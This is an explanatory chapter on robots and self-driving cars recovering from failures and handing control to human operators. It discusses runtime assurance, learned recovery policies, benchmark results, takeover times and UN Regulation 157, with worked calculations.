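Every company that Senator Edward J. Markey asked assured him that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. His staff also ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo puts the median one-way delay for its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. That is far too short to hide the bus's stop arms, which had been out while four cars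 went by.

A car's right to overrule people protects least on the questions it needs them to answer. When a car asks an agent whether a bus has active signals, it does so because it is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The right protects best against errors the car can detect by itself, such as an instruction to drive towards a wall, which it can refuse because its own sensors detect the wall.

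A more careful car would treat the answer as evidence. Suppose that it is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 5 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32.

That is still far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to about 2 per cent if the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when both look at the same poor image. A "Yes" would need no second opinion, because waiting unnecessarily for a bus wastes only a little time. The NTSB has not published the car's confidence level or how much weight it gave the answer.

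One wrong answer isn't enough to tell how often remote agents make mistakes or how many they prevent. Estimating either would require the number of requests, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had solved the problem, since most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

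## Letting the robot choose its own recovery

A robot's proposal is useful only if the operator answers it. If the operator is still busy when the countdown at the ramp ends, a Grade 3 robot can only stop, while a Grade 4 robot can choose another recovery itself, such as taking the corridor.

Most robots that choose their own recovery share a four-part design. A *task controller* does the job, such as driving from valve to valve. A *monitor* scores the current situation using a risk estimator or a failure predictor. One or more *recovery policies* can take over from the task controller. A *switching rule* uses the monitor's score to determine which program has control and when the task controller gets it back. Designs differ mainly in how much of this engineers verify beforehand and how much the robot learns.

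### Verified backups and safety filters

The task controller may be a neural network that nobody can prove safe. The *Simplex* architecture pairs it with a much simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the task controller. Protecting an unverified component in this way is called *runtime assurance*.

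The switch has to happen at the last check before it would be too late. The inspection robot needs 50 cm to stop from full speed. If its monitor checks the distance to an open hatch ten times a second, the robot travels 5 cm between checks. At 57 cm it can safely wait, since it will still have 52 cm at the next check. At 54 cm it must brake, because the next check would come at 49 cm. The threshold is therefore 55 cm, plus an allowance for measurement error.

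The proof holds only when its assumptions are true. For example, a stopping distance measured on dry concrete is too short for an oily floor, and a monitor cannot brake for a hatch that its sensors miss.

A Grade 4 robot needs several backups, such as braking, reversing and lowering its arm, because a single backup that always brakes is still a fixed response. The robot must pick one that will still work.

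A *safety filter* leaves the task controller in charge but alters its unsafe commands. At each moment it looks for the command u that is closest to the one the task controller wants:

minimise (u − u_task)², provided that the robot can still reach safety after u.

For the hatch, u is a speed. The robot's stopping distance is roughly 2v² metres at v metres per second, so at a distance of x metres the filter allows at most √(x/2) m/s. That is 0.4 m/s at 32 cm and 0.2 m/s at 8 cm. The robot slows down smoothly, whereas a Simplex monitor would have made it brake hard. But the filter doesn't plan a way out. If the task controller keeps commanding the robot forward, the filter slows the robot until it stops at the edge of the hatch, and it then needs a recovery policy to get away.

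### A learned recovery policy

Engineers can verify a backup only if they know how the machine moves and where the dangers are. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for robots that have to learn both, such as one that must take a milk carton out of a fridge without tipping it over. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

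The robot has two policies. The task policy learns only to do the job, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce danger. A *safety critic*, which is a neural network, scores each action a that the task policy proposes in a state s:

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Here c is 1 at the step when a violation such as a spill occurs and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An attempt ends with its first violation. The robot carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold ε. Otherwise, it takes an action from the recovery policy.

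With γ = 1, the score is the probability that a violation will ever happen. A smaller γ makes distant violations count for less. With γ = 0.9, a spill certain to happen in ten steps scores 0.35, and one certain to happen in twenty steps scores 0.12. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger a recovery in the first case but not yet in the second, so the choice of γ also determines how early the robot acts.

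A robot normally has to spill milk many times to learn about spills. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduced such failures by training the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision, before the task policy started to learn. When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, their program records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Otherwise the task policy would not learn that its unsafe proposals are followed by a lack of progress, and would keep making them.

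They compared the method with five earlier ones that handle the task and the constraints together. The tests used six simulated settings and a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the real robot. Unlike a verified backup, it comes with no proof of safety for a machine whose motion nobody has modelled. The robot stays out of danger if the critic's scores are right and the recovery policy lowers them, and it has to learn both the scores and the policy from data.

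### Reflexes, habits and plans

A robot with several ways to recover should try the quick and simple ones first. In *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, McGhan, Murray and colleagues arrange them in three layers. The reflexive layer is the low-level control software that spacecraft already have. The habitual layer holds policies engineers prepare in advance for familiar problems. The deliberative layer makes new plans within a risk limit set by ground operators.

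In the version McGhan and colleagues built, the deliberative layer divides the allowed chance of a collision equally among the obstacles. With five obstacles, for example, a limit of 1 in 100 allows 1 in 500 for each. The planned route passed very close to the forbidden slopes when the limit was 1 in 100, but kept well away from them when it was 1 in a million.

Each layer passes a problem upwards when it cannot solve it within the limits it has been given. McGhan and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated Mars rover that met three problems in turn:

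1. An obstacle that was missing from the coarse map blocked the way. The habitual layer found a detour within its power limit and did not involve the deliberative layer.
2. A motor deteriorated and the rover began to use more power. The habitual layer could no longer reach the next waypoint within its limit, so the deliberative layer made a more cautious plan with a looser power limit.
3. The motor failed completely. The deliberative layer could find no plan within the operators' risk limit, so it stopped the rover and contacted them.

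McGhan and colleagues used simplified algorithms in the upper two layers, chose the faults themselves, and report no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the layers can work together but not how often they would succeed. The design also has a trade-off that applies to robots on Earth. Sending more decisions to the deliberative layer makes the rover more flexible but slower, while leaving them to the lower layers lets it drive faster but leads to wasteful backtracking when something unexpected blocks the route.

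### When switching pays

A recovery can spoil a run that was going well. Let p be the chance that the present run is failing, r the chance that a recovery saves a failing run, and d the chance that it spoils a good one. Switching to the recovery policy changes the chance of success by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when

p > d / (r + d).

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the robot should switch when p is above 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Switching raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points at p = 0.4 and lowers it by 6 at p = 0.1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to r, so a recovery that is as likely to spoil a good run as to save a failing one is worth trying only when p is above 0.5.

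In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues at the AI company Writer applied the inequality to whole sets of tasks, with p as the share that fails when nobody intervenes. They tested language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) rather than robots. When a monitor predicted that an agent would fail, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent could read.

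The monitor separated failures from successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yet on questions that require several facts, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, depending on the version of the intervention. Another agent, GLM-4.7, started at 70 per cent and lost at most four percentage points with the same monitor.

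Recovery can cause more failures than it prevents, even when the monitor catches most failing runs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor flags 90 per cent of the failing runs and 10 per cent of the good ones, giving 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If recovery saves 10 per cent of the flagged failing runs and spoils 40 per cent of the flagged good ones, the robot gains 9 successes and loses 36, a net loss of 27. Cutting the false alarms from 90 to 18 would produce a net gain of about 2. With the original monitor, a better recovery that saves 30 per cent and spoils 10 per cent would produce a net gain of 18.

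Intervening can also help overall when it spoils more than half of an agent's good runs, if the agent has few good runs to spoil. In a pilot test of 50 simulated household tasks, interventions saved about 12 per cent of one agent's failing runs (r) and spoiled about 56 per cent of its good ones (d). Intervening would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82 per cent of the time. It failed 89 per cent of the time, and in the full test interventions raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching any intervention on. Fifty runs will give only a rough estimate of r for a robot that usually succeeds, because few of the runs fail, and only a rough estimate of d for one that usually fails, because few succeed.

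The inequality counts successes, and a robot that manages risk must also account for severity. If a failing run causes L units of harm and a spoiled one M units, the threshold becomes

p > d × M / (r × L + d × M).

Suppose that the inspection robot's failure would be a fall costing 100 units and that a needless recovery would at worst cost it the inspection, worth 5. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1 as before, the threshold drops from 25 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A robot above a walkway should therefore retreat on slight evidence, while one picking up cups should usually carry on. This assumes that the recovery itself is harmless, which is not always true. (Recoveries that cause harm are a separate problem.)

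### Acting only when the pilot would be too late

Another way to satisfy the inequality is to wait until p is close to 1. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, does this. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The system does nothing while the path stays clear of the ground by a set margin. When the margin is about to disappear, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot.

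The computer pulls the aircraft up while the manoeuvre can still work, but by then a pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up already. A pilot who has not may be disoriented or may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, so the aircraft is very likely heading for a crash. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of an exercise, although it could matter more in combat. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots' lives.

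Acting so late suits this danger because the ground does not move, the map shows where it is, and engineers know how an F-16 climbs. The inspection robot could also wait until late to avoid an open hatch, but not a technician, because it cannot calculate the technician's next step. The aircraft system also has only one manoeuvre, for one danger, so in the terms used here it is a fixed response with a well-chosen trigger.

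### Calling a stronger policy

Robots that handle objects fail in too many ways for a single prepared manoeuvre to be enough. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) tried handing control from a lightweight policy to a better one when the first got into difficulty. Chen, the sole author, works for the company KAIKAKU and published the results in June 2026. All the tests were in simulation.

The smaller policy was SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, and the stronger one was π0.5, with about 4 billion. A failure predictor similar to SAFE had an AUROC of 0.76 when given the first 30 per cent of a run. The system could not switch policies during the first fifth of a run. After that, if the predictor's score crossed its threshold, π0.5 took over for at least 30 steps and returned control to SmolVLA only after the score had stayed low for a while.

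A stronger policy may help whenever it takes over, so Chen tested whether the predictions were useful by running two comparisons with about the same amount of help. *Blind* switching called the stronger policy equally often and at similar stages of a run, but without using the score. *Random* switching called it at the same rate at random steps. Each method made 700 attempts from the same starting positions. SmolVLA alone failed in 646 of them.

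| Method | Failing runs saved | Good runs spoiled | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | – | – | 7.7% |
| AEGIS | 65 of 646 (10.1%) | 10 of 54 | 15.6% |
| Blind switching | 30 of 646 (4.6%) | 17 of 54 | 9.6% |
| Random switching | 33 of 646 (5.1%) | 10 of 54 | 11.0% |
| Rolling back and retrying with SmolVLA | 15.5% | – | 20.5% |
| Stronger policy all the time | 31.9% | – | 36.0% |

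AEGIS used the stronger policy on 38 per cent of steps, and choosing those steps by the score saved about twice as many runs as choosing them blindly or at random. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the simulator did not always give the same result when Chen repeated a run. When he redrew the results from the repeated runs, the typical advantage shrank from about 5 percentage points to between 2 and 3, though it never disappeared.

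Rolling back to an earlier point and letting SmolVLA try again saved 15.5 per cent of the failing runs, more than AEGIS did, without using a stronger policy. Chen had included this simpler method as a baseline that used a similar amount of computing.

With the table's values for AEGIS, an r of 0.10 and a d of about 0.19, the switching inequality gives a threshold failure rate of 65 per cent. SmolVLA failed 92 per cent of the time, so switching raised its success rate. With the same r and d, switching would lower the success rate of any policy that fails less than about two thirds of the time. The value of d is rough, because it comes from only 54 good runs, and it would probably be lower for a better policy that set off fewer alarms. Still, these results are weak evidence of how switching would affect a robot good enough to put to work.

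### Retracing the last movements

Landeg and Tambe tested a method of recovery in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (October 2026). When a small network predicts failure, the robot arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again from there. The method needs neither a stronger policy nor examples of recoveries.

The program stores the arm's actual movements, not the ones the policy commanded. If a table blocks the arm, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened. The program also reverses the gripper's actions, so an arm that retreats past the point where it grasped a cup releases the cup. Objects may stay where the failed attempt left them, and the retreating arm may even push them further away.

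They tested the method on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several steps each.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with backtracking | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The arm's retreat counted towards the time limit, so backtracking's advantage did not come from extra time. On three sets of shorter tasks, the policies already succeeded in 85 to 99 per cent of runs, and backtracking mostly made little difference, sometimes lowering the success rate slightly. Landeg and Tambe explain why improvement is difficult here with an equivalent of the switching inequality. On one of these sets, π0.5 had 124 successes for every failure, so a recovery that spoiled 1 per cent of the successful runs would lose more runs than it could gain by saving every failing one.

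The results also depend on the alarm threshold and the length of the retreat. With π0.5 on the long tasks, the best version triggered at a predicted failure probability of 0.99 and retreated 50 steps. Triggering at 0.90 and allowing retreats of up to 150 steps lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. Retreating only 50 steps at the same 0.90 threshold raised it by 0.8 points, so frequent alarms did the most harm when each one took a long time.

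Chen's results are hard to reconcile with Landeg and Tambe's. On LIBERO-Spatial, the task set Chen used, SmolVLA succeeded in 85 per cent of Landeg and Tambe's runs and 7.7 per cent of Chen's, while π0.5 succeeded in 98 per cent and 36 per cent respectively. Landeg and Tambe allowed twice the usual number of steps, but their tests on long tasks suggest that extra time adds only a few percentage points. Something else in Chen's set-up probably made the tasks much harder for both policies, which is another reason not to apply the AEGIS figures elsewhere.

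Nobody was available to help the arm in these simulations. Even with backtracking, SmolVLA failed almost a third of the long tasks, and on a real robot a person would have to deal with those failures or accept them. Trying again cannot help when the cup is broken or the job needs a different approach.

### Recovering, checking and asking for help

*Recova*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), tests real robots that can choose between different recoveries and call a person for help. When a ring catches on the tip of a peg, for example, the robot pushes the ring down instead of repeating the movement that got it stuck.

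An AI agent first builds a simulated copy of the workstation, tries the task there and works out recoveries for the failures it meets. On the real robot, a vision-language model then monitors the work in a loop:

1. It checks camera images at intervals to see whether the task is finished or has gone wrong.
2. If something has gone wrong, it names a recovery, such as standing a fallen tile upright. The robot carries it out only if its recovery policy has been trained on it.
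3. Afterwards the model compares the scene with the images from the start, to judge whether the task can continue.
4. If the robot has no suitable recovery, or if the recovery fails, a person takes over and demonstrates what to do. The demonstration becomes training data.

With the check in the third step, the robot resumes only when the scene looks workable again, rather than simply retrying. The system also calls a person when the robot has stalled even though nothing in the scene is out of place.

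Liu and colleagues tested two-armed robots on four tasks, including packing a pencil box and stacking rings, with 20 trials of each. The original policy succeeded in 23.8 per cent of trials. Further training on runs and demonstrations collected with the loop raised this to 77.5 per cent, and adding the recoveries raised it to 87.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better task policy rather than from recovering after failures. The recoveries added 8 successes in 80 trials, so part of that gain may be chance.

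On the one task with results reported by round, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. But seven episodes are too few to conclude that the robot no longer needs help. If a person had to step in during 30 per cent of episodes, seven in a row without help would still happen about one time in twelve.

A later session gives a better idea of the remaining work. Four robots ran at once for 14 minutes, and people controlled them for 11 per cent of their combined time, or about six of 56 robot-minutes. If one person did all of it, they were busy for over 40 per cent of the session, and two robots that needed help at the same time would have had to take turns. An operator of four inspection robots could probably cope with that load in a laboratory, where a stuck ring can wait, but on the ramp the second robot would need something safe to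 do while it waited.

### Continuing, recovering or calling a person

Recova relies on a general-purpose model to judge whether the robot should continue, recover or ask for help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, tests how well such models make this choice. One part has 540 decisions, each based on two to eight pictures from a robot's work. The model can proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover, or hand over to a person. Recovery is the right answer when the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. If damage is continuing or the robot has no reliable remedy, it should hand over to a person.

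A decision counts as complete only if the model chooses the right option, identifies the danger and gives a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 61.5 per cent of its decisions complete, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60.9 per cent. The best open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reached 26.9 per cent.

Those averages include requests that a model should simply refuse, and the leading models do well on these. Cui and colleagues also give the error rate at each stage of a decision, which we can combine to calculate how often a model got every stage right in the two situations that matter most for Grade 4.

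| Model | Recoverable failures handled correctly | Cases for a person handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26% | 8% |

The models make different kinds of mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22.2 per cent of the recoverable failures to a person, and it did not carry on in 42.1 per cent of the cases where that was safe. These mistakes waste an operator's time and would be tiresome for an operator with four robots. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover by itself in 84.9 per cent of the cases that needed a person, which is much more dangerous. A model also has to understand the failure as well as choose the right option. Qwen usually chose recovery when recovery was right, but in nearly half of those cases it misunderstood what had gone wrong.

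Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored low here, also monitors the robots in Recova. It may still do that job well, because in Recova it gets narrower questions about a familiar workstation, along with the original scene for comparison. Its low score is a reason to test a monitor on the questions it will have to answer, and to limit the robot to recoveries it has practised, as Recova does.

The pictures came from a video generator because many of the accidents would be too dangerous to stage. No robot carried out the answers, so "handled correctly" means that another AI model judged the answer to match a reference approved by experts. That judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 sampled answers. A match with the reference does not show that a proposed recovery would have worked, and trials of other methods on real robots suggest that many would have failed.

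Training for safety can also make a robot less able to recover on its own. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples, which raised its share of complete decisions from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent and stopped it attempting recoveries in cases that needed a person. But the share of recoverable failures that it handed over rose from 7.1 to 55.6 per cent, and it handled only about 2 per cent of recoverable failures correctly from start to finish. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss that operators would often be called to failures the robot should have been able to fix.

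## Handing control to a person and back

When a robot has no suitable recovery, or no permission to use one, a person has to take over. This fallback, which designers often count on to be safe, works only if the person can understand the situation and act before the danger arrives, and then does better than the robot would have.

### Six stages in eight seconds

In a handover, the robot detects that it needs help and notifies the operator. The operator regains awareness of the situation, decides what to do and acts. The robot then needs time to carry out the command, so the effect comes a little later. All six stages have to fit into the time T before the robot reaches the danger:

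detection + notification + awareness + decision + action + effect ≤ T.

The inspection robot is 4 m from the ramp and driving at 0.5 m/s, so T is 8 seconds. The times in this table are invented but plausible.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The robot recognises that the ramp is too steep | 1.0 |
| Notification | The alert crosses the radio link | 0.25 |
| Awareness | The operator finds the right screen and takes in the scene | 3.0 |
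| Decision | The operator chooses the corridor | 2.0 |
| Action | The operator takes the controls and steers, and the command crosses the link | 1.25 |
| Effect | The robot turns away from the ramp | 2.0 |
| Total | | 9.5 |

The handover needs 9.5 seconds, but the robot has 8. Detection and the turn leave 5 seconds for the operator and the link, which need 6.5.

The easiest solution is for the robot to slow down. If it covers the first half metre at full speed while detecting the ramp and the remaining 3.5 m at half speed, it takes 15 seconds, which leaves 5.5 seconds to spare. A car on a busy motorway has less to gain from slowing down, because a sudden drop to half speed is itself dangerous.

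### How long people need

Most measurements of handovers come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Takeover time therefore includes the time the driver needs to become aware, decide and start to act, but not the time the action takes to have an effect.

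Average takeover times vary widely between experiments. In the 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review summarises, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In one simulator experiment, younger drivers needed 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in dense traffic. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds, presumably because those drivers were watching the road.

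The average response time is a poor basis for a design, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one experiment, younger drivers who were reading took a mean of 3.61 seconds to make a first input, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long upper tail, one such driver in twenty would take 7 seconds or more. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), whom Liang and colleagues cite, concluded that this may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

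Suppose that the inspection robot's operator needs 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 and the same kind of distribution. At full speed the other stages leave the operator 4.5 seconds, which is enough in about 35 per cent of handovers. At half speed they leave 11.5 seconds, which is well above the average needed but still enough in only about 95 per cent of handovers.

People also take longer to take over when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, drivers with 5 seconds took over after 2.05 seconds on average, and drivers with 10 seconds after 2.60. The extra time is mostly helpful, since drivers under pressure tend to overreact. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended and found a mean margin of 6.00 seconds beyond a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But they also found that very long budgets make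 takeovers worse, partly because a driver who sees no danger may take the request for a false alarm. They recommend predicting how long each driver will need in the specific situation and adding a margin, instead of giving everyone the same budget.

Remote operators probably need longer than drivers because they cannot feel the machine move, and they see only what its cameras show. When volunteers supervised a four-legged robot in a trial by Jiang and colleagues, the robot took 11 to 14 seconds to get going again after an alert. Six seconds is therefore optimistic for the operator of four robots.

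The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describe a different handover. The vehicle notifies the remote operator during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The operator connects and assesses the scene, but takes over only once the vehicle has reached a safe state, and then chooses between driving it remotely and assisting it. This order removes the time limit, as long as the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop.

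### The ten-second rule for cars

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for handovers in cars that keep their own lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. It calls the request to take over a *transition demand*. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration.
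2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, it escalates the demand and adds a vibration if there was none.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. This brings it to a standstill, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s².

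After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. When it knows of a problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it would have to issue the demand at least 524 m ahead unless it slows down while waiting. For roadworks or a fallen load that it could not foresee, it issues the demand on detection, however little time that leaves. It must keep driving in the meantime and brake hard if a collision is imminent.

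Under the same assumption about the distribution, ten seconds would be enough for about 99 in 100 of the younger drivers who were reading. The inspection robot could not wait that long at full speed, because it would travel 5.5 m while waiting and then stopping, and only 3.5 m remain after detection. At half speed it would need about 2.6 m, which is within that limit.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must find at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Any film on the car's own screen stops as soon as the demand begins. The inspection robot could use similar checks,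 since it should not rely on an operator who has left the room or is busy driving another robot.

This version of the regulation entered into force in January 2023, and later amendments do not appear to change the timing. One concerns lane changes and the system's status after an engine start, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. A draft due for a vote in March 2027 concerns approvals for cars that operate in several countries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The regulation's scope may shrink, however. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from the regulation if they are approved under the rules for automated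 driving systems.

### Losing track

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator who glances at the right screen perceives the ramp at once, but takes longer to understand that the half-raised arm makes the ramp dangerous and to judge how many seconds are left. An operator who has been watching another robot has to work out from scratch what someone driving this one would already know.

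Supervising a robot is dull, which makes it harder to take over. Liang and colleagues list long passive monitoring among the causes of fatigue, which leaves people less able to regain awareness when the robot hands them control. A very reliable robot could therefore have a less alert operator than an unreliable one.

A quick takeover does not prove that the person understands the situation, so handover tests that measure only time would miss poor awareness. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness looked up and pressed the switch sooner, but awareness added little to explaining when they made their first conscious input. In another experiment, drivers given seven seconds to take over did so in about 2.9 seconds on average, yet showed low awareness of the traffic.

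Ships have a similar problem. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe actions by remote operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They distinguish a backup operator who monitors incoming information and decides whether to step in from one who stands by until the ship sends a takeover request. The operator of four inspection robots is mostly on standby, which requires fewer staff but lengthens the awareness stage.

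Even an alert operator may be unable to help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that learn, points out that human intervention offers limited protection when the operator lacks information, time or authority. For example, an operator who needs the shift manager's permission by phone to take a robot across a walkway may lose the robot despite having enough information and time.

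### Who has control

During a handover, the robot and the operator may both steer, or each may think the other is steering. The second mistake is easy to make over a radio link. If the robot gives up control as soon as it sends its alert, and the alert is lost, nobody will be steering.

The robot should stay in control until it receives the operator's request to take over, and the operator's screen should show the change only after the robot has confirmed it. If the confirmation is lost, the robot has given up control while the operator is still waiting to take over. No number of further confirmations can rule this out, so the robot also needs a rule for what to do when it receives no commands, such as stopping after half a second.

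Regulation 157 applies a similar principle. Holding the wheel after a transition demand switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that the driver is looking at the road. Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which a driver could mistake for automated driving. Emergency braking and similar protections stay on. A robot's designers must also choose which protections stay on under manual control, and the operator has to know which they are, because an operator who expects the robot to brake for people will drive it differently from one who doesn't.

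### What the handover message should contain

The message can shorten the awareness and decision stages, if it answers what the operator would otherwise have to find out:

- which robot is calling, and about what danger;
- how much time is left;
- what the robot is doing now, and what it will do if nobody answers;
- anything unusual about its condition, such as a raised arm, a heavy load or a weak link;
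- what it does not know;
- how to take control, and which protections stay on.

For the ramp, the message might read: "Robot 3. Ramp too steep, 3.5 m ahead. Arm half raised. Slowing down, will stop in 13 seconds. Cannot tell whether the ramp is wet. Hold the grip to drive. Obstacle braking stays on." At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, the operator would need 8.5 seconds to read these 34 words, which is longer than the whole handover can last when the robot is moving at full speed.

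So most of the content has to take another form. A spoken "Robot 3, ramp" takes about a second and works while the operator is looking elsewhere. Software can automatically bring the robot's camera view to the front of the screen with the ramp outlined. It can show a countdown and a small drawing of the robot, including its arm, beside the view. The rest can wait until the robot has stopped. Until then, the software can also hold back routine messages from the other robots, much as Regulation 157 requires a car to switch off the driver's film.

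### Giving control back

Returning control to the robot gets less attention than handing it to the operator, perhaps because it seldom happens in a hurry, but it can also go wrong. For example, an operator might steer the robot round the ramp, return control and move on to another screen. The robot has no record of why the operator avoided the ramp, so it turns back to go up it, because that is the shortest way to the next valve.

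Regulation 157 sets out when a driver may switch the system on, and most of its conditions also suit handing control back to a robot. The driver must switch it on deliberately, be seated with the belt fastened, and be available to take over again. The car must have passed its self-check, have no fault that affects safety, and have a working data recorder. The road and weather must be within the system's limits. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the 2023 text allows reactivation only after a new engine start.

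The inspection robot needs a few conditions more:

1. The cause of the handover has gone, or the operator has recorded it, for example by marking the ramp as closed on the map.
2. The robot has worked out its position again, since wheel slip or a lifted track during manual driving may have upset its estimate.
3. It shows what it intends to do next, and the operator accepts this.
4. The operator watches it for a short while before leaving.

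The last condition also appears in the process that the teleoperation experts described, where the remote operator monitors the vehicle after handing back control, then disconnects. The monitoring takes perhaps ten seconds. A robot that takes back control automatically also needs a margin between the risk at which it calls for help and the risk at which it takes over again. If it calls for help above a risk of 20 per cent and takes over again at 19, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. ThriftyDAgger, the method that limits how often a robot asks for help, avoids this with a much stricter condition for returning control to the robot.

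### Whether the person does better

All this effort assumes that the person will make things better. That assumption failed in Austin when an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it fails with robot arms.

Eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning. They stepped in whenever they thought it was failing or making too little progress. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained an expert policy for each task and a function that estimates how far any action leaves the arm from its goal. In 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, the person's action was better by this measure than the one the robot would have taken, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two at random.

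Similarly, 30.1 per cent of whole interventions left the task further from completion than when they began, and only 17 per cent made progress as fast as the expert policy would have. After an average correction, the arm needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. This suggests that taking over partway through a task is harder than doing the whole task, though people presumably also took over in more awkward positions.

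People mostly stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, not when the robot made a bad movement. Waiting is natural for a supervisor, since one odd movement may mean nothing, but the problem had already developed by the time they acted.

These results do not apply directly to the ramp. The participants saw the arm through two camera views and could control only its position and gripper, so clumsy controls may explain part of the result. The score also favours the expert policy's way of doing the task, and Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who grasps an object from the other side may lose points for a good plan. Above all, the score measures progress towards a goal, and a person who is slow at putting a can in a box may still be good at keeping a robot off a steep ramp. On the other hand, the arm was still learning, and a person would find it harder to improve on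 a well-trained robot.

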